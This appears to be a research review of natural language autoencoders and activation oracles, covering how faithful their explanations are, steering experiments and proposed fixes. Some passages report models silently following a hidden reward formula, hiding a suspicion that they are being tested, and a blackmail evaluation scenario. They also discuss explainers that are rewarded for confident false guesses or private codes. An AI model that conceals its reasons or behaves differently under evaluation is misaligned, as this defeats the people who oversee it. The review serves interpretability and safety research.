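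Guessing can earn a higher reward even when most guesses are wrong. Suppose the error is 0.30 if an explanation mentions "a Korean king", 0.20 if it gives the right king's name and 0.32 if it gives the wrong one. If the verbalizer is right 28% of the time, which is the share of true claims about entities for Opus 4.6, naming a king gives an average error of

0.28 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.32 = 0.286

which is lower than 0.30. In this made-up case, naming a king pays whenever the guess is right more than one time in six. Each wrong name makes its own reconstruction slightly worse, so it isn't filler, a helpful near miss or a code. The reward keeps it because the verbalizer can't tell in advance which names will be wrong.

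### Which explanation fits which autoencoder

The false claims from the released Qwen NLA seem to be a mixture of guesses and near misses. A single detail adds almost nothing, but the details together convey the subject, and tests with an outside listener showed no sign of a private code. Anthropic's deletion results for Opus 4.6 fit the same account, although its rewording tests don't rule out a code carried by meaning. Gemma's NLA has some private conventions, but their importance is unknown. False claims have clearly become a private code only in Dingeto's template stories, where the verbalizer had to fill in blanks about things the target model had not yet read.

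## Does identifying an internal state amount to explaining it?

An explanation could get every fact about the text right and still be wrong about what an internal state does: whether it is a plan, a suspicion or just a trace of the last few words. Šekrst and Geld argue that a reward for rebuilding the state can't answer this question. Their argument has four steps:

1. To rebuild an activation, the listener needs only a description that picks it out.
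2. A description can pick out a state and still misstate what the state does.
3. The score credits a clause for where it moves the rebuilt vector, whether or not the clause is true.
4. So a high score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that the state really plays the role the explanation gives it.

One of their examples links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The part about "sorry" may be all the listener needs to identify the state. If so, the explainer could drop the part about bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and lose little or no reward. Researchers could test these explanations by suppressing the state. If the model then delivered bad news more bluntly, that would support the original explanation and count against the one about social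 class.

Their other example comes from an experiment of this kind. Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they replaced its internal feature for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". The original internal state could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Both refer to Texas, so an idealized listener that recovers only Texas would score them equally, but only the first helps a reader see how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Because both descriptions are true, the example shows that a description can leave out an internal state's role, not that it can get the role wrong. A description can also identify something while misstating a fact about it, as with Donnellan's man who was not drinking a martini.

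### Does a complete description settle the role?

One could object that fully identifying an activation does settle what it does. The model's later layers receive nothing else from that position in the text, so the vector and the model's weights together determine its effects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a similar idea to suggest that an explainer may report honestly even if the target model would not, because the explainer's reward favors a comprehensive description of the activation.

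But only someone who can run the model can work out the effects from the vector. A reader has just a few sentences of English, and a sentence can determine an internal state's role without mentioning that role, as "the Lone Star State" does. The descriptions are also far from complete, since the NLAs for Claude models left 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

Another objection is that explanations may seldom misstate an internal state's role, even if they could. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main case studies with other methods, which supported the explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and it reported 491 without comment. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. Attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output, supported this.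 In another, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian, and the NLA explanations kept referring to a Russian-speaking user. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

These successes are less impressive if a language model could have guessed the causes anyway. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, described four behaviors from the case studies to two older Claude models and asked for the five most likely causes of each. Neither model had access to the explanations. For every behavior, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six attempts out of ten, and usually in all ten. Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. But the explainer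 is also a language model with the same kind of background knowledge, so it could get such causes right without reading them from the activation.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

The best evidence against the claim that roles ride along for free comes from experiments in which researchers edited an explanation and then watched the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Opus 4.6's couplet about the man and the carrot, where the explanation at the end of the first line kept mentioning a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. The difference between them,

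Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

points from rabbits towards mice. They added it to the model's own activation h at that one position:

h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

α sets the steering strength. At α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the rebuilt vector had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

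Since the edited text contains the word "mouse", the vector might make "mouse" more likely whatever the model was planning. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at one position in the formula, averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations and steered with the average. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edit left the words "odd" and "even" unchanged, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief that came before the choice. They also warn that small changes to the prompt alter the behavior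 and that they couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

Šekrst and Geld accept both results but deny that the results vindicate the score. In their view, the reconstructor maps "penalized" to a different region of activation space from "rewarded", and the model may then respond as if its prompt had said that even numbers are penalized. This shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. They also point out that researchers learned about the state's role by steering the model, and that a misleading word would have had just as high a reconstruction score if it led to the same region.

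I think both sides have a point, but about different things. The experiments do show something about what the words mean to the reconstructor. If "rewarded" had been a private code for something unrelated, replacing it with "penalized" should not have produced more odd numbers. But the experiments don't show that the original explanation was true, because a push towards mice could produce a mouse even in a model that had never planned a rabbit.

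*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (Hu and Greenblatt, 2026) includes a control that tests whether the content of an edited explanation matters. Gemma-3-27B was asked for the smallest positive whole number n for which 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ⁿ + 1 both have smaller factors. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The explanation of its activation mentioned Carmichael numbers, which pass a common test for primes without being prime, and 561 is the smallest of these. Editing the mistake out of the explanation and steering with the difference made Gemma answer 6. But vectors made from the explanations of other problems also corrected this answer 17% of the time. Across 65 promising problems, steering fixed 11 answers with the problem's own vector and 10 with a vector from another problem. For most of these mistakes, the content of the edit seems to have mattered little,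 and disturbing the activation in some way may have been enough. The reward experiment included random vectors, but a vector from an unrelated explanation would have been a harder test.

Šekrst and Geld propose using the same procedure to check individual clauses. If editing a clause leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged, the score is not evidence for that clause. If the vector changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as the clause implies.

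A defender of NLAs could also accept the whole argument and still treat a high reconstruction score as evidence, though not proof. Scores on tasks with known answers did rise with reconstruction quality. But most of those tasks can be solved from the text, and the relationship may not extend to what the model does. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found, in one setting, that better reconstruction of activations didn't necessarily bring better reconstruction of behavior.

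### Are explanations good because they help?

Šekrst and Geld assume that an explanation should be judged by whether it gets the causes right. An opposing view in philosophy judges it by what it does for the listener. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, build on the rational speech act model. Their listener has asked why something happened and will use the answer to make a decision. The quality of the answer is

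goodness = listener's expected reward after the explanation − expected reward without it

In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, a neighbor whose roof is also thatched, asks why because he is wondering whether to replace it. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them causes fires. "Because the roof was thatched" is a good answer if it is true and leads him to replace his roof. "Because of the drought" may be equally true but leave his decision unchanged, in which case its goodness is 0.

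The theory includes causation through the meaning of "because". A literal listener takes "the house burned because it was thatched" to be true only if the thatch helped cause the fire. Without this rule, too many statements would count as explanations. Learning that a man takes birth control pills might make his failure to get pregnant less surprising to someone who knows little biology, but the pills aren't the reason. This meaning also lets a listener infer more than the words state. If Alice says she is tanned because she was in Rome, Bob can conclude that it was sunny there, since otherwise being in Rome couldn't have caused the tan.

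Harding and colleagues say that causation matters only for what it helps the listener do. The speaker often can't know what that will be, so the researchers propose a stand-in called the manipulation game. The listener chooses one thing to change and scores a point if changing it would alter the outcome. The score is averaged over the ways the world might have been.

The goodness formula doesn't require an answer to be true of the case at hand. Suppose that thatch or faulty wiring can each start a fire, that half of all houses are thatched and that 1% have faulty wiring. A tiled house burns down because of its wiring. In the manipulation game, it is better to change the roof than the wiring, because the roof determines whether there is a fire in 99% of cases (whenever the wiring is sound), while the wiring determines it in only 50% (whenever the roof is tiled). A listener who doesn't know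 how fires start and hears "because of the wiring" may well choose the wiring. "Because of its thatched roof" is false, but it directs the listener to the roof and so scores higher. The false answer teaches the listener something useful about fires in general but misreports the cause of this one. Someone investigating why a model misbehaved on one occasion needs an accurate report of that occasion.

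Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, tested the idea that helpful explanations are good ones on directions for finding treasure. Fifty people saw 24 complete maps and wrote a message for each, 1,200 in all, to a partner who could see only the area nearby. A language model turned each message into a plan, and a simulated partner followed it. The message's score was

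utility = −α · replanning − β · path length + γ · success rate

where α, β and γ are weights and replanning counts how often the partner had to go back to the message for a new plan. The researchers then picked a low-scoring, a medium and a high-scoring message for each map. Fifty other people rated these messages, another 50 looked for the treasure without any message, and 150 looked for it with one.

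Messages shortened people's paths by about 8 steps on average, and each higher level of quality shortened them by nearly 4 more. Higher-scoring messages also got better ratings. But 15 messages appealed to human raters and often failed with the simulated partner, while 19 did the reverse. Messages in the first group were more than twice as long and full of exact directions, where a single wrong step could throw the simulation off course.

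These experiments support the view that people value explanations they can act on. They give little reason to expect explanations of activations to stay true, because most false messages fail in this task. If a message puts the treasure in the wrong corner, the partner goes to the wrong place. A listener that only rebuilds a vector doesn't test the message in this way. The explainers could also see the map, and Zhou and colleagues didn't measure truth separately.

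### Predicting what the model would do instead

A harder task for the listener is to predict how the model will respond when the input changes. Suppose again that a classifier labels a film review negative only because of the word "tedious". The explanation "The review calls the ending slow" lets a listener guess the label, but it also suggests that deleting "slow" might change the label, which is wrong. The harder task therefore penalizes an explanation for pointing to a word that the classifier ignored.

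*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used this task to measure how well models explain themselves. It compares a predictor model's accuracy with and without the explanation:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The predictor sees the original answer with or without the explanation, so revealing that answer in the explanation does not increase the gain.

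The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The altered questions came from real records that differed from the originals in at most two features. Explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests the models had some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacked.

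Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictor models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and its explanation was that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although the numbers were still equal.

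So the task catches false reasons only when they lead to a wrong prediction. Claude's false account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 would still pass, because a listener who believed it would predict 96 for 37 + 59, and Claude would presumably answer 96.

### No gain from reading activations

Karvonen and colleagues used this task to test tools that read activations. Their system searches for surprising behavior in responses to real prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B got the range of a short random-number function wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names apparently caused most of the errors.

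Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes how often a behavior occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if the shift was at most 15. A predictor read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true, either without help or with up to five calls to one of three tools: an NLA, a sparse autoencoder with labeled features, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

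The results below cover 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

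No tool improved any predictor's performance, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. Using more calls, more positions in the text, better prompts or a different target model didn't change this.

This may be because the NLA's output usually described both the thing the edit would change and the behavior, but almost never connected them. A judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only three (0.6%) of the 479 claims where the edit did matter. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor had already learned from the conversation. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument well, since the explanations name what is present but leave out its effects.

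Some explanations did improve or worsen the predictor's answers. In one conversation, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped Gemma from looking it up. But the NLA's explanations kept mentioning famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had supplied the name from its own knowledge and that changing the default would have no effect.

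The tools can still be useful despite this result. NLAs helped investigators find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model, and the clue was a topic that appeared nowhere in the prompt. In ordinary behavior, the cause is usually in the prompt, which the predictor already has. The test also excluded methods that intervene on the model, because intervening would be nearly the same as running the edit.

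No one had trained these tools to predict the effects of edits, either. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models directly on that task, the models improved, even on kinds of prompts they hadn't seen in training. But Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict the other's behavior as well as their own, so this experiment, unlike *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave no sign of special self-knowledge. Training on full written explanations gave mixed results. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Changing the listener's task therefore narrows the gap between identifying and explaining, but the one attempt to train written explanations for the new task didn't reliably produce true ones.

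### Hidden reasoning or a good guess?

Hu and Greenblatt asked whether NLA explanations can reveal reasoning that a model does silently. They had three open models answer about 900 competition problems immediately, without written working. Then they read the explanation of the last activation before the answer. The table covers the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B each got 45 right.

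| What the explanation contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, somewhere | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

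The best explanations look like a student's worked solution. For the slope of a line through two points, one explanation gave the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2.

But the explainer might have recovered the problem and the answer from the activation and then made up the steps between them. That would also explain why reasoning appears mainly before right answers, since it is easier to make up steps that lead to a right answer than to a wrong one. Or the models may have guessed on the problems they got wrong, so there was no reasoning to report.

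Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation explanations from the problem statement alone, without access to the activation, and compared their reconstruction scores with those of the real explanations. A single imitation usually scored worse than the real explanation, but the best of ten scored about as well. So an account of a model's reasoning can earn about the same reward as the real explanation even if its writer knew nothing about that reasoning.

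The NLAs were also too imprecise to track the details of a calculation. When Hu and Greenblatt varied the price in a problem about cans of soup, guessing the average activation for every version was more accurate than using any of the NLAs. Gemma's NLA picked up the changes in price, but its errors were larger than the differences it had to capture. A more accurate NLA might do better.

### Claims about being tested

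Safety researchers especially want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would in real use. Nobody can observe that suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should raise or lower it and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly.

Anthropic read the explanations at 50 random positions in each of Opus 4.6's responses, and counted a response as showing test awareness if any of the 50 mentioned a test. By this measure, it reports awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested moved the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations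 where Anthropic tried it. Rewriting test questions to sound like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations where this was tried, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Šekrst and Geld reply that these results show only that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use. A state that represents artificial prompts, or the format of benchmark questions, would respond to all these changes in the same way. The grading partly supports this objection. The explanations counted as aware included some with benchmark references such as "GPQA-style question" and "swebench task format", but a model can recognize the style of a question without believing that anyone is testing it. The explainer might also have read only "difficult chemistry question" from the activation and added the benchmark's name from its own knowledge.

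The counting rule also makes the percentages hard to interpret. If only one explanation in 200 mentioned a test, about 22% of responses would still count as aware (1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure is useful for comparing evaluations but doesn't show how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

In one evaluation, the measure could be checked against what the model wrote. The model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. In some responses, Opus 4.6 wrote that the scenario looked like a test. The NLA detected this awareness less often than the model stated it, partly because 50 positions cover little of a long response. But the explanations didn't mention the suspicion even right next to the words that stated it.

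## What keeps explanations true while they stay informative?

No remedy researchers have tried guarantees that explanations are both true and informative. They have changed the explainer's reward, given the explainer a more demanding listener and checked its text afterwards. Each approach reduced false claims in some setting, but usually also made the text vaguer, lost information or discarded answers.

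### Paying for true claims

The most direct remedy is to charge the explainer for falsehood, as the truth weight does in the rational speech act model. Bazzani and Mossing tried this on NLAs for Qwen3-8B. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, they ran 50 more with an extra term in the reward:

reward = −‖h − AR(z)‖² + β · (s − 5)/4

Here s is a score from 1 to 9 that Claude Opus 4.8 gives the explanation, and β is 0.0213. The best score adds β to the reward, and the worst subtracts β. This is a small amount, but the differences in reconstruction error between explanations of the same activation are also small. Bazzani and Mossing chose β so that the judge would account for about half of the variation in reward.

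The judge compares each explanation with the passage and with four sampled continuations of it, so predictions about the coming text count too. Its instructions are to give the most credit to specific, correct claims, give almost none to vague ones, and penalize false ones heavily. Claims the judge can't check, including those about the model's inner state, don't affect the score.

The extra rounds substantially raised the share of checkable claims that were correct, but they also made the explanations less sensitive to injected concepts. The researchers measure this sensitivity by adding a concept's vector to the model's activations while it reads an unrelated document, then checking whether the explanation mentions the concept. Scores on the other tests did not meaningfully decline.

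The judge's reliance on the text may explain the loss. If researchers inject "volcanoes" while the model reads about tax law, an explanation that mentions volcanoes is right about the activation but wrong about the passage. Training against a judge who sees only the passage could teach the verbalizer to leave out whatever the passage doesn't support. Similarly, Lek and colleagues say they left the source text out of their reward because it would bias explanations away from what can be extracted from the activation alone. An auditor already has the text, so the main reason to read an explanation is to learn what only the activation contains.

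### True but vague

Bazzani and Mossing first penalized false claims throughout training. The number of false claims fell, but apparently because the explanations became vaguer and more hedged rather than more informative. For the passage about Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA invented an event at Loyola Chicago. The supervised NLA described an academic event or presentation, "likely university setting involving students or program involvement". This avoids naming the wrong university, but it would fit many other passages.

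This is the opposite failure to "a robin", and closer to calling the thrush "a bird", which is true but leaves the listener guessing. Each added "or" makes a claim harder to falsify and less informative. Denamganaï's measure of informativeness, −log μ, quantifies the loss. A specific statement that is true of one activation in 10,000 scores 9.2, while a hedged version that is true of one in 20 scores 3.0.

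The judge's instructions gave vague claims almost no credit, but a small reward can still be better than a likely penalty. Suppose a correct name earns 1 point, a wrong name loses 1, and "a Korean king" earns 0.1. If the verbalizer is right with probability p, naming a king earns p − (1 − p) on average, which exceeds 0.1 only when p is above 55%. In the earlier example with reconstruction error alone, naming a king was the better choice whenever the guess was right more than one time in six. A verbalizer that is right 28% of the time therefore does better by guessing under the reconstruction reward and by staying general under this one.

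Staying general is honest when the activation doesn't contain the name, but it is a fault when the verbalizer drops details it could have recovered. A lower rate of false claims doesn't show which of these happened. The short final phase only partly fixed the loss of detail. Opus rated those explanations 3.6 for vagueness, compared with 3.2 before the 50 rounds.

A reward can also penalize omission explicitly. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to reconstruct a short source text from its last activation. A separate, frozen model then answered one question about the gist and one about a detail, using only the reconstructed text. The reward combined the scores for these answers with a score for names and numbers:

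name score = 2 × matches / (names and numbers in the source + names and numbers in the reconstruction)

An invented name lowers this score by increasing the denominator, while a text with no names gets 0. Suppose the source contains four names and the reconstruction has one of them, so it scores 2/5, or 0.40. Adding a correct second name raises the score to 0.67, and adding a wrong one lowers it to 0.33. A guess therefore raises the expected score when it is more than 20% likely to be right. This part of the reward discourages vagueness much more than the invented point system above does, but it discourages guessing less.

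Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to copy source texts, then used preference training to favor reconstructions with higher rewards. With a small Qwen model reading activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the gist score rose from 0.35 to 0.63 and the detail score from 0.43 to 0.62. The best competing method scored 0.45 for gist and 0.53 for detail. On clinical summaries, a kind of text outside its training data, the method produced made-up patient names far less often than models trained to answer questions.

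The main drawback was repetition. The share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 37%. The share of questions answered fell from 97% to 89%. A separate, larger Qwen model both supplied the training rewards and judged the main results, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge. Because the target is the source text, even a perfect score would not show what the model does with the information.

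### Better reconstruction, worse auditing

Training for reconstruction may also remove useful information from explanations because it adds too little reward, and a truth reward doesn't correct this. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs, covering four versions of their method. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered mathematics problems immediately, and a judge checked whether the explanation mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. They also used the test of whether an explanation reveals when a passage of prose was written. Scores on both tests improved early in training and then declined, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

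Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces details that do little to help reconstruct the vector with details that help more. An explanation is limited to 150 tokens, so a clause about the method of calculation takes space from other details that might help. Stopping training early would preserve some of the lost details. But for most of training, explanations kept getting better at mentioning injected concepts and at revealing a word the model had learned to keep secret, so no single stopping point suits every audit.

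In the extreme case, an explanation simply copies the passage. The copy is true and can help the listener a great deal, but someone who already has the passage learns nothing from it. Bazzani and Mossing saw partial copying when they gave the verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive positions instead of one. The longest match between an explanation and its source averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the passage, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-position NLA. The copying did not clearly lower the auditing scores, but a judge of factual accuracy would never penalize it.

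### A listener that considers several possibilities

Lek and colleagues changed the listener's task. An ordinary reconstructor returns one vector, so a text gets credit only if it changes the average of the activations it could describe, and some useful information doesn't change that average.

Their example has four equally likely activations, which point right, left, up and down:

(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)

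Suppose an activation can point right, left, up or down, and the true one is (1, 0), which points right. The explanation "horizontal" is true and rules out up and down. But right and left cancel out, so the average of the remaining possibilities, μ(z), is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four. The lowest possible average error, 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖, is therefore 2 with or without the explanation, so training on this error doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing "horizontal".

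Flow-NLA, their alternative, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation:

x = a·h + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and the reconstructor has to work out which part of x is noise. The text can now help by excluding activations that the noisy copy leaves open. In the paper's illustration, b/a is 0.6 and the noisy copy, divided by a, is (0.55, 0.5). This lies about as close to "up" as to "right":

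| | Chance that the activation is "right" | Chance that it is "up" | Best estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 51% | 44% | (0.48, 0.41) | 0.44 |
| "Horizontal" | 96% | 0% | (0.91, 0) | 0.008 |

(The figures follow from the paper's set-up by Bayes' rule.) The word "horizontal" removes "up" from consideration and almost eliminates the error.

The full reward adds up the errors in predicting the noise over a wide range of noise levels. If there is almost no noise, the reconstructor can recover the activation without the text. If there is almost nothing but noise, the task becomes ordinary reconstruction again. About 96% of the variation between better and worse explanations came from the levels in between. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" raises the average reward by about ln 2, or 0.69. This matches the information the word provides, which is the same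 as the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

Lek and colleagues compared the two rewards on three models. Utility here is the plain average of their three scores for classifying the source text, picking its continuation and predicting the model's response:

| Model and reward | Utility | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 84.1 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
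| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 83.3 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ordinary | 87.6 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 88.3 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, ordinary | 82.4 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 81.1 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The share of bad claims is 9 to 17 percentage points lower with Flow-NLA, and utility is about the same. Flow-NLA does slightly worse on the harder questions about pairs of similar texts. For Qwen and Gemma, a mismatched explanation misleads the judge slightly less than under the ordinary reward, which suggests that Flow-NLA explanations carry a little less information about their own text.

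Even so, most checkable claims remain unsupported or contradicted. Flow-NLA kept the share of such claims near or below its post-warm-start level during training. So the new reward mostly keeps the problem from getting worse, and the model still tends to make such claims, as it did after the warm start.

It is also unclear why the new reward has this effect. The four-direction argument shows that Flow-NLA rewards more kinds of information, but a false statement could carry that information too. If the verbalizer always wrote "vertical" for horizontal activations, a jointly trained reconstructor could learn the code, and the reward would be just as high. Lek and colleagues state that their reward does not guarantee that explanations are supported by the source text or faithful to the model's processing.

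### Training on questions with known answers

An activation oracle is trained without reconstruction. Its training data pair activations with questions whose answers researchers already know, such as whether the model was instructed to discuss quantum mechanics. This training rewards correct answers directly, but only for the kinds of questions in the training data.

Outside that range, released oracles are vague and unreliable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) found that their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently false when the researchers pressed for specifics. The oracles scored at or near chance on all three tasks that they couldn't solve by recovering nearby text. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem, for instance, the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.

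Asking a model a question can lead it to invent an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 into an oracle and asked it about a case involving electronic locks. It made up a theory that users had chosen the name "C4YOURSELF" to be memorable. Slightly rewording the questions also shifted test scores by as much as 10% in either direction. They argue that an unprompted description is better evidence because no question has suggested its content, as when an NLA mentions Russian without being asked.

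Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trace part of the problem to the training questions. Many of the earlier questions asked for details of a prompt that may be hard to recover from the activations, and an oracle trained on them learns to guess or to be vague. Claude's warm-start summaries for NLAs have the same fault.

For their new data, Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the model's activations while it wrote that text. They also trained the oracle on text the target model had written, gave it activations from five neighboring layers and inserted those activations more strongly.

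| Measure (higher is better) | Original recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Overall benchmark, adjusted for chance | 0.244 | 0.435 |
| Avoiding hallucination | 68.8% | 84.6% |
| Specificity, adjusted for chance | 0.076 | 0.205 |

Both faults therefore became less common together, which the late truth reward for NLAs didn't achieve. Hallucination got worse at one stage, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the new questions leading the oracle to make more specific claims. They still describe the gain in capability as marginal and say the oracle hallucinates frequently.

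Their attempts to add a judge's reward went badly. Preference training was unstable, and the language model they used as a judge had trouble telling good answers from bad ones even with written criteria. Reinforcement learning improved some scores and lowered others. Bazzani and Mossing's judge had an easier task because it could compare most claims with a passage, whereas no such passage exists for judging whether an answer gives real insight into a model's reasoning.

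### Staying close to the starting style

NLA training already includes a safeguard, the penalty for text that the warm-start verbalizer would have been unlikely to write. For an explanation z, this penalty is proportional on average to

log [probability of z now / probability of z after the warm start]

The penalty is large for garbled text because the warm-start verbalizer almost never produced it. But if that verbalizer was equally likely to write "Loyola Chicago" and "Cornell", the penalty is the same for both, even when only one is correct. So the penalty keeps explanations readable, but it doesn't make them any truer than the starting text.

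*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA with a false warm start. A penalty for leaving the starting point could only help preserve that NLA's falsehoods. The normal NLA lost accuracy during training despite the penalty.

A more truthful starting point might help more than a stronger penalty. Bauer and colleagues propose collecting many explanations of one activation and building training questions from the topics on which the explanations agree. The questions would then be based on material that a verbalizer can recover repeatedly instead of guesses about what the activation contains, though nobody has yet shown that this works.

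### Reading and filtering the output

Readers can also guard against false claims without further training. Anthropic advises reading for themes and confirming findings with an independent method before fully trusting them. Reading for themes helps, but more than a third of Opus 4.6's thematic claims were still false. It also discards true details that an investigator may need.

Repetition is a second clue that a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared explanations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more often true. However, neighboring activations share most of their context, so a verbalizer may make the same wrong guess at each one. A recurring theme can also mislead even when accurate, as the mentions of famous streamers did in the xqc example.

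Bauer and colleagues measured a stricter version of this rule. They asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and kept the answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases passed the filter. Out of 1,000 cases, a reader would get about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with about 466 right and 534 wrong without the filter. The filter is useful to someone who must not act on a false answer, but it discards too many right answers for someone looking for leads.

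Agreement between an oracle's answers works as a filter only when its errors vary. An oracle that offers the same few numbers for every arithmetic problem could give matching answers that are wrong. A useful control is therefore to give the oracle an activation from a different context, or no activation at all. If the answer doesn't change, it probably came from the oracle's own knowledge or response biases. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends the no-activation control as a standard check, alongside tasks that can't be solved by recovering the nearby text.

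### What to measure and report

Since a gain on one measure can hide a loss on another, researchers should report at least three numbers separately:

| Measure | How to obtain it | What can score well anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Listener success | Score on the task with the right explanation, compared with the score when explanations are swapped between items | A false description, a private code or a copied passage |
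| Truth of claims | A judge with the source counts supported, contradicted and undecided claims | "The model is processing text" |
| Specificity | Questions about pairs of items that differ in one detail, and a count of specific claims | An invented name |

Slava Chalnev's NLA shows why identification accuracy isn't enough. Denamganaï notes that the NLA's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the training loop worked, not that the explanations were good. Simple linear classifiers also did better than the explanations at classifying the same activations.

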